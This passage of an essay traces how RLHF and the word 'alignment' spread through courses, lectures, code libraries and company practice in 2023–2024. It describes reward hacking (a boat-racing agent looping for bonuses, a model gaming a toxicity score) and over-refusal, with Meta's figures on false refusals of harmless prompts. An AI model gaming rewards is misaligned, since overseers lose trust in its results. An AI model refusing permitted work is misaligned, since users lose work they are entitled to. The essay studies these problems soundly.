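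Her account of incentives explains why companies adopted RLHF better than it explains where the method came from. Christiano's team developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, years before companies had chatbots to sell. RLHF suits products because customers and raters can judge them in similar ways. Dai and Christiano disagreed about the danger, but they agreed that a chatbot's polite behavior was not evidence that the danger had been dealt with.

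### Did practitioners hear any of this?

The arguments were easy to find. Hugging Face's speakers recommended the Alignment Forum to their audience on 13 December 2022, the day Christiano's essay appeared there. Nobody seems to have recorded how many listeners visited it, and there is no good evidence of how many engineers read any of these essays or papers.

Scott Alexander brought part of the debate to a wider public on his popular blog, Astral Codex Ten. He used ChatGPT's lapses to argue that AI companies could not control their products, noting that it could explain what it was supposed to do and then do something else. Christiano, who had read the blog's comments, thought the commenters were too worried about chatbot censorship, an issue he wanted to keep separate from alignment.

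At least one teacher of practitioners, Nathan Lambert, knew the technical criticism well, since Casper and colleagues thanked him for comments on their survey. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in the later course based on his textbook, calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem. It introduces them as what developers use when there is no right answer, as in choosing the better poem or the kinder tone. That covers disagreements of taste but leaves out the harder case in which a right answer exists and the rater can't recognize it.

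Two of the explainers discussed earlier, Raschka's and Wolfe's, came out after the survey. Raschka's has no warning about oversight or catastrophe, and the warning in Wolfe's comes from the 2020 summarization paper. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the way engineers learn. Engineers read the papers that describe a technique and may never see the essays that dispute what it is for.

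By 2024 one commenter on Grietzer's essay believed that the larger AI community had learned simply that "RLHF is an alignment technique" and had come to associate alignment with reliability. The commenter cited a workshop at a major machine learning conference, which was a poor example because "aligning" in the workshop's title refers to bringing theorists and experimentalists together. The commenter may still have been right, but showing that would take evidence from practitioners.

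## 2023 to 2024: courses, university lectures and meetups

Courses give better evidence than essays of what practitioners learned, because they set exercises and quizzes. The largest was "Generative AI with Large Language Models", which DeepLearning.AI, an online school founded by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, launched with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in June 2023. AWS's launch post, *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, described about 16 hours of material over three weeks, for data scientists and engineers who wanted to build applications. Coursera's course page, *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, showed 422,187 enrolments on 19 May 2026. That total includes everyone who signed up over almost three years, even those who never reached the third week, which covers RLHF.

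### Models behaving badly

The first lesson of that week is called "Aligning models with human values". In the current edition, *Generative AI with Large Language Models* (2025), it lasts just over three minutes, and the optional lesson on PPO lasts almost fourteen. According to *Week 3 Part 1*, a set of notes that follows the lecture transcripts, the lesson begins with headlines about "models behaving badly": toxic language, aggressive replies and detailed information about dangerous topics. It attributes this behavior to the internet text that models train on. It then introduces helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as principles that guide developers in the responsible use of AI. Anthropic's researchers had introduced the same three words in 2021 as a way to practice working on alignment problems.

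The course explains the procedure clearly, using an example in which labelers rank three replies to "My house is too hot". Several people rank the same replies so that a labeler who has misunderstood the instructions stands out. The sample instructions tell labelers to judge correctness and allow them to check facts online. The lecturer says that humans are no longer needed once the reward model is trained. This is a simplification, since Christiano's Pong experiments had already shown that training can require new human feedback along the way.

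Training continues until the model is "aligned based on some evaluation criteria", such as a threshold for helpfulness, or until it reaches a maximum number of steps. The lecturers call the result a "human-aligned LLM". In this usage, alignment means reaching a score that a team chooses, so training can complete it.

The lecturers name some limits of RLHF. One is reward hacking, as when a model learns to avoid toxicity by calling every product "most awesome" and "most incredible", and they recommend the usual KL penalty to prevent it. Another is that labelling is expensive. They also warn that a model trained to be helpful may tell someone how to get into a neighbour's WiFi, and they suggest trying Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. The limits they name don't include the case where a careful labeller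 follows the instructions and still can't tell that an answer is wrong.

One quiz question comes close to that case, but its answer is misleading. The question is how RLHF can align a model with human preferences, and the answer marked correct is that RLHF "can enhance the interpretability of generated text". The explanation given is that feedback can teach models to offer insights into how they reach decisions. Feedback can teach a model to write explanations that people like, but raters have no way to check whether those explanations describe what happened inside the model. A learner who got full marks here would have come to trust the model's account of itself more than the method justifies.

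In the final lab, learners train FLAN-T5, a small Google model, to summarize conversations. The lab's title promises "more-positive summaries", the lecture measures toxicity, and AWS describes the lab as a way to increase harmlessness and to see the effect of RLHF on aligning a model with human values. All of these labels refer to much the same number. In the lecture's version, a reward model gives each text one score for "not hate", n, and another for "hate", h. The reward is n. The toxicity score is the probability the reward model assigns to hate,

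e^h / (e^n + e^h)

averaged over many summaries. If n is 3 and h is −1, the toxicity is about 0.02. A summary that politely reports the opposite of what somebody said could score just as well. So could both versions of the file-access repair, the safe one and the one with the hole, because neither contains an insult. Training against this score would give a model no reason to prefer the safe one.

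The lecture's before-and-after test also uses a reward model that detects toxic language. A lower toxicity score gives the learner good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards a target, but very little evidence about whether the target was a good one. Some learners wanted more to do, and one Coursera reviewer complained of "executing someone else's pre-baked code".

### Setting an application's values

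DeepLearning.AI followed this with a short course on RLHF alone, made with Google Cloud and released on 13 December 2023, according to DeepLearning.AI's course record. Karpathy had told developers in May that RLHF was research territory, but Ng now told them that it could be useful even to someone who was only "building an application whose values you want to set".

The examples are more modest than the word "values" suggests. Ng describes a model that could answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or with a full sentence, and says people may find one more natural. The instructor, Nikita Namjoshi of Google Cloud, says RLHF excites her because it helps with tasks that have no single correct answer. In *How does RLHF work*, the main conceptual lesson, she tells developers to define their "alignment criteria" before collecting data, and suggests aiming for responses that are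 more useful, less toxic or more positive.

A year earlier, Christiano had asked for a similar separation of the technique from its uses. But he also wanted work on the technique to concentrate on answers people can't easily check, which a course about tasks with no correct answer excludes by definition.

In the exercise, learners first open a preference dataset. Namjoshi's running example is a summary of a post by someone who wants to travel around Europe before university. They then look at a second dataset, which contains only prompts. A ready-made pipeline on Google's servers trains a reward model on the first dataset and uses it to tune Llama 2 on the second with PPO. To save time, it adjusts only a small share of the parameters. The course page explains that learners then examine the loss curves and compare the tuned model's answers side by side with the original's.

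A reward model that gave each completion a 50% chance of being preferred would have a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the loss settles well below that, the model has learned to predict some of the labelers' choices, but the loss would be just as low if all the labelers made the same mistake. The side-by-side comparison is a better check. It works well for a summary of a single paragraph because the learner can read the original, but few language model outputs are as easy to supervise.

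Namjoshi says in the introduction that RLHF doesn't solve all the problems of truthfulness and toxicity. She also says that the dataset records the preferences of the people who labelled it, "not human preference in general". The published description is less careful than she is and calls RLHF "currently the main method for aligning LLMs with human values and preferences".

The earliest reviews displayed for IBM's Coursera course, *Generative AI Advanced Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, date from March 2025, so it came out at the end of this period or soon after. The course advertises skills "that employers are actively seeking", and learners practise instruction tuning, reward modelling, PPO and DPO with Hugging Face's libraries. The syllabus describes DPO as a more direct way to align models with human preferences, and says that learners aren't expected to understand PPO or reinforcement learning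 in depth.

| Course | Length | Enrolments on Coursera | What learners measure or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLearning.AI and AWS | About 16 hours | 422,187 (19 May 2026) | Toxicity before and after training |
| DeepLearning.AI and Google Cloud | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2,983 (9 January 2026) | Loss curves, and answers side by side |
| IBM | 9 hours | 29,295 (24 October 2026) | Scores for tasks such as sentiment analysis |

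The middle figure is too low to compare with the others because it covers only Coursera's version of a course that DeepLearning.AI also offered free on its own site. Still, most people who learned about RLHF in a course probably did so in one week of a broader one. There were few other courses on RLHF. Coursera's list of its ten most popular, with DeepLearning.AI's and IBM's at the top, even includes one on storytelling for video games.

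### What an exercise can measure

An exercise lasting about an hour has to produce a result the learner can see by the end. Toxicity is ideal because a classifier can score a thousand answers in minutes. Preference also works if the answers are short. These measures correspond to the second aim, helpfulness and harmlessness, and to the part of instruction-following that a reader can judge quickly.

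For the third aim, teachers can describe the danger but can't assign comparable homework, because a small model that summarizes phone calls has neither the power nor the plans to cause a disaster.

The format only partly excuses the courses for leaving out the oversight problem. A lab exercise could reward a model for passing two easy tests of each program, then run the full set of tests. Learners would see whether the share of correct programs rose with the reward. Wen and colleagues did something like this in 2024. Even in the AWS lab, adding a factual accuracy score beside the toxicity score would have raised the question of whether accuracy improved with the reward. In an hour, learners could also have found that this check works only when the teacher has a better test than the one used for training, and that sometimes nobody has one.

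### University lectures

University teachers had more time and mostly said more about what could go wrong. An early example is a Princeton lecture from autumn 2022, before ChatGPT, which showed students how GPT-3's answer to a question about risk-free investments changed with the prompt. GPT-3 recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theorist, and a house after one in the style of a blog post. After a "helpful" prompt, it had no comment. The slides introduced helpful, honest and harmless as "a way" to make alignment concrete for language models. They also described alignment as mostly separate from malicious use and failures of capability. The Codex team had drawn the same distinction in 2021, but the commercial courses didn't make it.

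In early 2023 Jesse Mu, a doctoral student, gave the lecture on RLHF in CS224N, Stanford's well-known course on language processing. A transcript survives. In *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Mu (2023) explained the purpose of RLHF with the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Ordinary training can penalize a model equally for replacing "fantasy" with "adventure", which keeps the sentence true, or with "musical", which makes it false. Mu said this objective was not aligned with what users want.

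Mu then showed the step that lets a model learn from a human judgement at all. The aim is to raise the average reward, the sum over all possible answers s of p(s)R(s), where p(s) is the model's probability of writing s and R(s) is the reward. Training needs the gradient of this sum, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Nobody can differentiate a person's opinion. But the gradient of p(s) equals p(s) times the gradient of log p(s), so the gradient of the whole sum is

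the average of R(s) × gradient of log p(s)

over answers that the model itself writes. A program can estimate this by sampling some answers, and R(s) enters only as a number. Mu's illustration is a reward of 1 for any sentence that mentions a cat and 0 for the rest, which amounts to ordinary training on the sentences about cats. The formula works equally well for any source of rewards, including a mistaken rater.

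Mu reached that conclusion a few minutes later, though not from the formula. He showed a boat-racing program that OpenAI had trained to maximize its score, which drove in circles collecting bonuses while on fire, and called it an example of AI misalignment. He suggested that chatbots may make things up because training rewards answers that seem authoritative. On what he called the "AI alignment problem", he passed on a warning from his Stanford colleague Percy Liang that RLHF is the main tool available, people are poor supervisors, and the likely result is systems that seem to do the right thing but are subtly wrong. Mu also repeated a joke that RLHF is the third worst way to align an AI, after prompting and instruction tuning.

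This is the oversight problem, and Mu taught it to a large class within months of ChatGPT's release. He said that some people might expect to reach artificial general intelligence by scaling up RLHF, but that fundamental limits such as made-up facts might prevent it. He treated the flaw more as an obstacle to progress than as a danger, and didn't discuss catastrophe as such.

A year later, Sharma (2024) reused many of Mu's slides in *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF* and added a reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations: "humans generate suboptimal answers". A safety researcher might have used the same words to explain why comparisons would eventually fail too.

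In course notes at the University of Southern California, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Cho (2023) included a footnote defining an aligned system as one that advances its intended objectives and a misaligned one as pursuing some other objectives. But the main text uses "aligned" for safety, hedging and friendliness. Cho gave the usual argument that judging is easier than doing, since many more people can appreciate good football than can play it. He was unusually frank in the last section, though, where he admitted: "I was not able to find a narrative that clearly motivated RLHF". He guessed that OpenAI had found the method useful for summaries in 2020 and wanted to apply it more widely.

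There was such a narrative, and it began in 2015 with concern about the safety of powerful systems. Cho probably missed it because of his sources. He credited three blog posts, including one from Hugging Face, and recommended Goldberg's notes on why reinforcement learning might help. All the explanations he considered concern whether RLHF makes a better chatbot than supervised training does. Anyone who looks only at that comparison to learn why RLHF was developed will find mixed results and no clear story, as he did.

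Many lecturers borrowed in this way. Yang credited the Hugging Face post and the CS224N lecture in *Learning from Human Feedback*, slides for another Stanford course. Anastasopoulos (2024) taught *LLM Alignment and Harms Typology* at a European summer school with slides from Johns Hopkins University, which share several opening examples with Stanford's. In his outline, he asks "How do we turn a LM into a ChatBot?" and answers with one word, "Alignment". A handful of explanations therefore reached many classrooms, and an omission in one of them could spread just as widely.

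The lecturers' own research may also have mattered. Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, gave a seminar at MIT on RLHF as the "key method behind ChatGPT's capabilities". His host was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked with Stuart Russell on the original value alignment problem. According to the abstract, the talk would cover the formal problem statement, the standard implementation and a less computationally demanding alternative.

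### A tutorial on data

On 24 July 2023 hundreds of researchers attended the tutorial that Lambert and Dmitry Ustalov gave at ICML, a major machine learning conference held that year in Hawaii. Ustalov later said he began his half by asking who wanted to do RLHF, and the whole room raised their hands. When he asked who wanted to annotate the data, he said, five or perhaps ten hands stayed up.

Lambert had again presented the method as a way to learn what is funny or ethical, with the slogan "Don't encode it, model it!" He also showed the two assumptions behind the 2018 reward-modeling paper: that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The oversight problem begins with the second assumption, which Lambert presented as part of the history. His open questions were about optimizers, scaling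 and access to good data.

He was more frank about evaluation, saying that having a person choose between two answers cost about $5 and was hard to reproduce. GPT-4 could make the choice for less than a cent, but its choice could depend on which answer came first.

Ustalov, who had worked on crowdsourcing for more than ten years, thought the core challenge was getting annotators to understand a task the way its designer does. Even a question like "Is this cat white?" needs instructions for a picture with two cats, or with none. He advised teams to collect more than 100,000 comparisons and to catch careless annotators by including answers from a weaker model, which a good annotator should reject.

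This is sound advice for the problem it addresses, but the rater who approved the faulty file-access repair understood the task perfectly. She would also have passed the hidden checks, because an answer from a weaker model is usually visibly worse. Quality control of this kind can identify people who aren't trying, but not a mistake that the designer of the check would also have made.

### Courses for safety researchers

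People who wanted to work on AI safety learned the same algorithm with the opposite emphasis. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, followed its 2024 session on RLHF with one on scalable oversight, so students learned about the method and its main unsolved problem within about a week. ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for safety research, has participants write much of the training loop themselves.

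The safety course's practice rewards are no more sophisticated than those in the commercial courses, though. One gives the model a point for every full stop it writes. Like Google's course, the safety course needs an exercise that can run in an afternoon. It differs in the reading that accompanies the exercise.

### Meetups and company seminars

Talks at meetups and inside companies are the worst-documented part of this history. Meetup organizers seldom kept attendance figures or a record of the audience's questions, and the surviving slides are often undated. Most engineers who heard about RLHF informally from a colleague left no record of what they were told. Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024* is a useful list of recordings, but it begins with talks by Lambert and Schulman, who were not typical speakers.

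Two undated pages show some of the range. Maven's *Mastering RLHF for Finetuning LLM* offered a workshop, since withdrawn, to technology managers, engineers and academics. The page called RLHF "the secret weapon behind ChatGPT and Llama" and a crucial step for improving a model's performance. It presented RLHF as a way to improve capability and did not use the word "alignment".

The other, from a seminar series at the software company Infocusp, is more serious teaching. It opens with the shoggoth drawing and describes RLHF as making a model's output fit human values, preferences and safety guidelines. It also counts restaurant and taxi ratings as a form of RLHF whenever they change the service. It then explains the whole method with a tiny model that uses only the digits 0 to 9. The base model learns to pick one of the last four digits and add one, so after 4, 5, 9, 1 it may write 5, 6, 0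 or 2. The next section, "Alignment (RLHF)", adds a preference that the first digit of the answer must come from the last digit of the input, which leaves only 2.

The seminar's author had no money to hire labelers, so a program generates the preferences. The method works well. For the input 6, 1, 7, 0, the reward model scores the correct answer, 1, at 4.98 and the runner-up at −0.84. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives a 99.7% chance that the correct answer is preferred. The notebook also explains well why training needs the KL penalty.

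An engineer who worked through the exercise would understand the mechanics better than most people who finished the Coursera courses. By then, people used the word "alignment" so loosely that they applied it even to an exercise like this one, which involves no person, harm or values. The program labels the data using the rule itself, so all its preferences are correct.

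## 2023 to 2024: how preference tuning was practised, and what companies did about safety

Engineers who tuned their own models after taking a course usually used other people's code, and they picked up its vocabulary. In 2023 and 2024, some of the best-known libraries began to call this tuning "alignment".

### The word in the code libraries

DeepSpeed (2023), a Microsoft team that writes software for training large models, did not use the word. In April it released DeepSpeed-Chat, which ran all three steps of InstructGPT's training from one script. Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSpeed-Chat*, promised a "ChatGPT-like" model and compared their system with others by speed and size. The reinforcement learning step for a model with 13 billion parameters took nine hours and cost $290 on eight rented chips. They explained in a footnote that begins "Very Important Details" that the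 price covers only this step, with 135 million tokens of text. They suggested a model a tenth of the size for people who had only a lunch break of an hour or two.

The evidence of quality was a short chat in which the tuned model calls itself a big fan of Microsoft and explains the company to a six-year-old. The reward model in the main example had 350 million parameters, and the model it scored was 37 times that size. This hardly matters in a demonstration of speed, but anyone who copied the set-up for a real product would have had a weak reward model.

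Hugging Face's library was called TRL, for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. The introduction to its version 0.7.0 documentation describes tools for training language models with reinforcement learning and doesn't mention alignment. A later introduction calls TRL a library "to fine-tune and align large language models". Users could run supervised fine-tuning with one command and DPO with another, then "test your aligned model" in a chat window. The sample code for PPO gives the model a placeholder reward of 1.0 whatever it writes, with a comment that the number could come from a person or another model. The algorithm works the same way whatever the source of the reward.

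*The Alignment Handbook* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, November 2023) offered recipes for aligning models "with human and AI preferences". The recipes covered supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO and rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. Each recipe is a settings file for one training run, which is carried out by a Python package named `alignment`. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that preference data had brought significant gains in helpfulness and safety, by which they meant harmlessness, and cited the InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers.

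The first recipe reproduced a chatbot called Zephyr, which had learned from another model's preferences instead of people's. *Zephyr* (2023) includes the chatbot's answers to the request "I want you to roast me". After supervised fine-tuning, it made fun of the user's burnt chicken and endless talk about a cat that had won an award for napping. After DPO, it gave a kinder answer that offered "constructive criticism" and recommended active listening, but didn't roast the user.

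Other libraries used "alignment" to mean the computing job. The documentation of *ChatLearn*, a framework for "large-scale alignment", reports how much faster the framework runs RLHF than DeepSpeed-Chat and another rival. Ludwig's *LLM Alignment with Preference Learning*, an undated guide, promises that the command used for ordinary fine-tuning can also produce outputs that "match human values and preferences".

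The name may have changed simply because TRL's developers had added DPO, which isn't reinforcement learning, and needed a broader term than the one in the library's name. The InstructGPT paper had already made "align" an accepted term in this sense. TRL's description later changed again, to a library that can "post-train" models, which suggests that nobody was very attached to "align".

### LIMA and alignment as a format

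In May 2023 a team from Meta and several universities proposed a theory to go with the narrow meaning. *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. In other words, a base model can already continue a text in many styles, and later training picks out the style of an assistant.

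To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote or edited the rest. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

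These are striking results for 1,000 examples, but they include ties, so 43% isn't the share of contests that LIMA won. LIMA and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, also differed in both base model and tuning method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Zhou and colleagues did not test what RLHF would add to LIMA. The InstructGPT comparisons, which held the base model constant, had favoured reinforcement learning.

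The test is also somewhat circular. If raters judge mainly by style, as Lambert found himself doing when he labelled data, a model that has learned only style will do well.

In separate experiments on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that better answers and more varied prompts helped, while more examples of the same kind might not. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale, with ChatGPT as the judge.

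The model's weakest results were on harmlessness. Only 13 of the training examples showed it refusing a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implied. A thousand good examples were enough to teach the model a tone, but not to teach it to reliably recognize a harmful request that is politely phrased.

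Practitioners could use LIMA's advice about data without accepting its hypothesis. *Deep Learning for Physicists* presents the advice as a lesson about quality, comparing LIMA's 1,000 examples to a few good hints from a teacher during office hours. Researchers have been more doubtful about the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that earlier studies had shown only that superficial methods work to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) says that the hypothesis's key terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", lack precise definitions.

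The definition matters more here than the experiment. If alignment means choosing a format, then a model that returns the flawed file-access repair with a clear explanation is fully aligned, and so is a polite system with dangerous goals. Zhou and colleagues weren't writing about such systems, but their paper had "alignment" in its title, and an engineer had no particular reason to look for another meaning of the word.

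### How DPO removed the reward model

A small team could collect 1,000 examples, but full RLHF was harder to manage. When Yao and colleagues tuned their 13-billion-parameter model on cheaper chips, reinforcement learning took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours. That stage also needed several models in memory at once, including the reward model and a frozen copy of the SFT model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip that step. They began with the usual objective, which is the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the SFT model. (They call the constant β.) The best possible solution has a known form, the one Shlegeris had used in his defence of RLHF. For a given prompt, the ideal model writes answer y with probability

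p\*(y) = p_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly write, so the formula had seemed hard to use in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(p\*(y) / p_SFT(y)) + λ log Z

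The reward for an answer therefore depends on how much likelier the ideal model is to write it than the SFT model, plus a constant for the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z is the same for both, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this gap into the reward model's loss, with the model in training (p) in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

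−log σ(λ log(p(y_w) / p_SFT(y_w)) − λ log(p(y_l) / p_SFT(y_l)))

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other. A language model can compute all four probabilities for texts it is given. Training needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write any answers while it trains.

This example uses the rater who preferred the flawed file-access repair to the careful one, with λ set to 0.5. The model in training starts out identical to the SFT model, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the flawed repair four times as likely as before and the careful one half as likely, the ratios differ by a factor of 8. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, multiplying by λ gives 1.04, and the loss falls to 0.30. When the factor reaches 20, the implied gap in reward is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20, the same as for the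 reward model that scored the two repairs 2.0 and 0.5.

DPO has learned the rater's mistake in fewer steps. The formula also gives each pair less weight as the model's ranking moves closer to the rater's. In this example the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

In its original tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single requests. Those models were much smaller than ChatGPT, but small teams cared more about DPO's convenience than about a narrow improvement in performance. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with far simpler code and more stable training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning and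 calls it an "alternative alignment method", keeping the term "alignment" that was already used for RLHF.

DPO did not reduce the cost of preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues noted that developers would prefer to reuse public preference data, and TRL's sample command does so with a copy of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A team that ran the command trained its model on the harmlessness judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers, without paying for labels of its own.

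It is hard to find out how many teams did any of this, and the closest available figure is an upper limit. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at US companies in 2024 and reported that the companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they ran in production. Preference tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, so its share was probably much smaller. The survey counted models rather than teams, and Menlo had invested in Anthropic, which sells ready-made models. Still, the figure fits Karpathy's advice to start with prompts, and most companies used models for which someone else had already decided what to refuse.

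### Llama 2 and its two reward models

Meta made those decisions on a large scale and published more about them than its rivals did. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described openly released models whose chat versions were trained on about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta had collected, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had made public. The paper defined RLHF as a way to align a model with "human preferences and instruction following", which covers the first two aims.

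They also explained how they had divided the annotators' time. They got better results when they replaced millions of demonstrations from other sources with 27,540 they had commissioned, a finding they compared to LIMA's. When they examined 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so they decided to shift more of the annotators' time from demonstrations to comparisons. The same evidence would have persuaded anyone trying to build a better chatbot, so talk of alignment doesn't explain this choice.

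Annotators compared answers for helpfulness and for safety in separate tasks. Anthropic had already found that the two can conflict, and Touvron and colleagues thought a single reward model might not learn both well, so they trained one for each. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63% of the time and the safety model 56%. On safety comparisons, the safety model was slightly ahead, at 64.5% to 62.8%. It agreed with annotators on 94% of the safety comparisons where they had called one answer "significantly better", but on only 55% of those where they could hardly tell the two apart.

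One example in the paper is an explanation of how swindlers set up a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The helpfulness model gave it 0.98 and the safety model 0.21. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

Training needs a single number, so Touvron and colleagues wrote a rule for choosing between the two scores. They used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Before rescaling, the Ponzi explanation gets 0.21 if they had tagged the question as risky and 0.98 if they hadn't. The cut-off of 0.15 was a compromise. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones.

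The team then varied the amount of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. Average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but some individual answers became less helpful. Asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained with 10% of the safety data wrote them and added a request not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it began by refusing and then offered a few mild ones. With 50%, it gave no jokes, only advice about being witty and kind. The safety model scored the version with jokes 0.18 and the final refusal 0.94.

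To measure such false refusals, Meta wrote 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. One asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model replied with a warning about cocaine. As Meta added more safety data, false refusals on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%, but on ordinary prompts they never exceeded 0.05%. This difference explains why Meta could regard the problem as rare while users who wrote fiction or asked about "killing" a computer process kept running into it.

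Meta also defined what counted as unsafe. Its guidelines listed crime, hateful or harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. None of these three categories covers a model that pursues goals of its own. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would be enough to explain a cautious refusal policy, whatever Meta's engineers believed about alignment.

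### The backlash against refusals

Christiano had predicted in December 2022 that irritating products would turn people against alignment. Some of the first to turn against it were hobbyists and developers who ran open models on their own computers. In spring 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, began releasing what he called "uncensored" versions of popular open chatbots, and in May he defended them in a blog post, *Uncensored Models*.

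Hartford explained that developers had trained many open chatbots on ChatGPT's answers, so the chatbots had copied its refusals and, he thought, its political leanings. He accepted that this was good for general use. But he argued that there is no single correct alignment, and that people of other countries, religions and parties should be able to have models that suit them. He complained that refusals hindered legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters. He also thought that a program on his own computer should do what he told it to, as his car and toaster did, and that people who wanted to add their own alignment needed an unaligned model to start from.

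His complaint about fiction was well founded, as Meta's own figures soon showed. His complaint about whose values a model had was also well founded, since OpenAI had admitted that its contractors and researchers could not speak for everyone. His argument from ownership is weaker. People choose where to drive their own cars, but laws still limit where and how fast they can go, because other people use the road.

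Hartford and Christiano wanted some of the same things but used the word "alignment" differently. In his post, Hartford uses it to mean refusals and the opinions that come with them, which he sees as an obstacle. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so by his definition an uncensored model that helps with the novel could be better aligned than one that refuses. Hartford's wish for a neutral model to which people add their own rules is also close to Christiano's separation of the technique from its uses.

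Many of the models Hartford worked on had never been through RLHF. They had learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT in supervised training, so his case is evidence about refusal policies much more than about RLHF. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that releases a model openly can't count on the refusals to last.

Companies did become less strict. Anthropic advertised fewer unnecessary refusals when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, and Meta did the same with Llama 3 the following month. Companies had other reasons for this besides the uncensored models. Meta had been measuring false refusals before Llama 2 came out, and such refusals lost companies money because paying customers disliked them, for reasons unrelated to politics.

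### What the laboratories did about catastrophic risk

On 5 July 2023, two weeks before Meta released Llama 2, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The post, written for the general public, explained that current alignment techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI. It said that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so these techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The InstructGPT announcement had left out this oversight problem 18 months earlier.

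Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. As in its August 2022 plan, OpenAI meant to have AI do much of the alignment research, starting with a system that could do this research about as well as a person.

The promise is the best evidence from this period that a company budgeted for the third aim separately from its products, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI spent. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI's leaders had announced that RLHF hadn't solved the problem, so they can't have neglected the work because they thought it had. Competition for customers is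 a more likely reason.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first of what came to be called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI followed in December with a *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a *Frontier Safety Framework*. The details differ, but in each the company names some dangerous abilities, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon or operating without human control, and tests its models for early signs of them. If a model reaches a set level, the company must have stronger protections in place before it releases the model or, in some cases, develops it further.

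The tests are meant to find out what a model could do if it, or somebody using it, tried to cause harm. They don't take into account how helpful people rate a chatbot. Christiano had proposed judging GPT-4 in much the same way.

The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and could rewrite them. The early versions covered misuse and dangerous abilities more fully than how to tell whether a model had goals of its own. Governments were pressing for something similar, so the frameworks can't be taken as proof that anyone wrote them out of conviction. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit that November, and 16 companies promised frameworks at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024.

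People at the leading laboratories could tell preventing catastrophe apart from tuning a chatbot, since their safety policies treated catastrophe as a separate problem with its own tests. In the same months, courses and code libraries were teaching "alignment" as the last stage in making a chatbot. An engineer could read the training recipe without ever coming across the policies, which were written for regulators, journalists and safety researchers.

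### What alignment benchmarks measured

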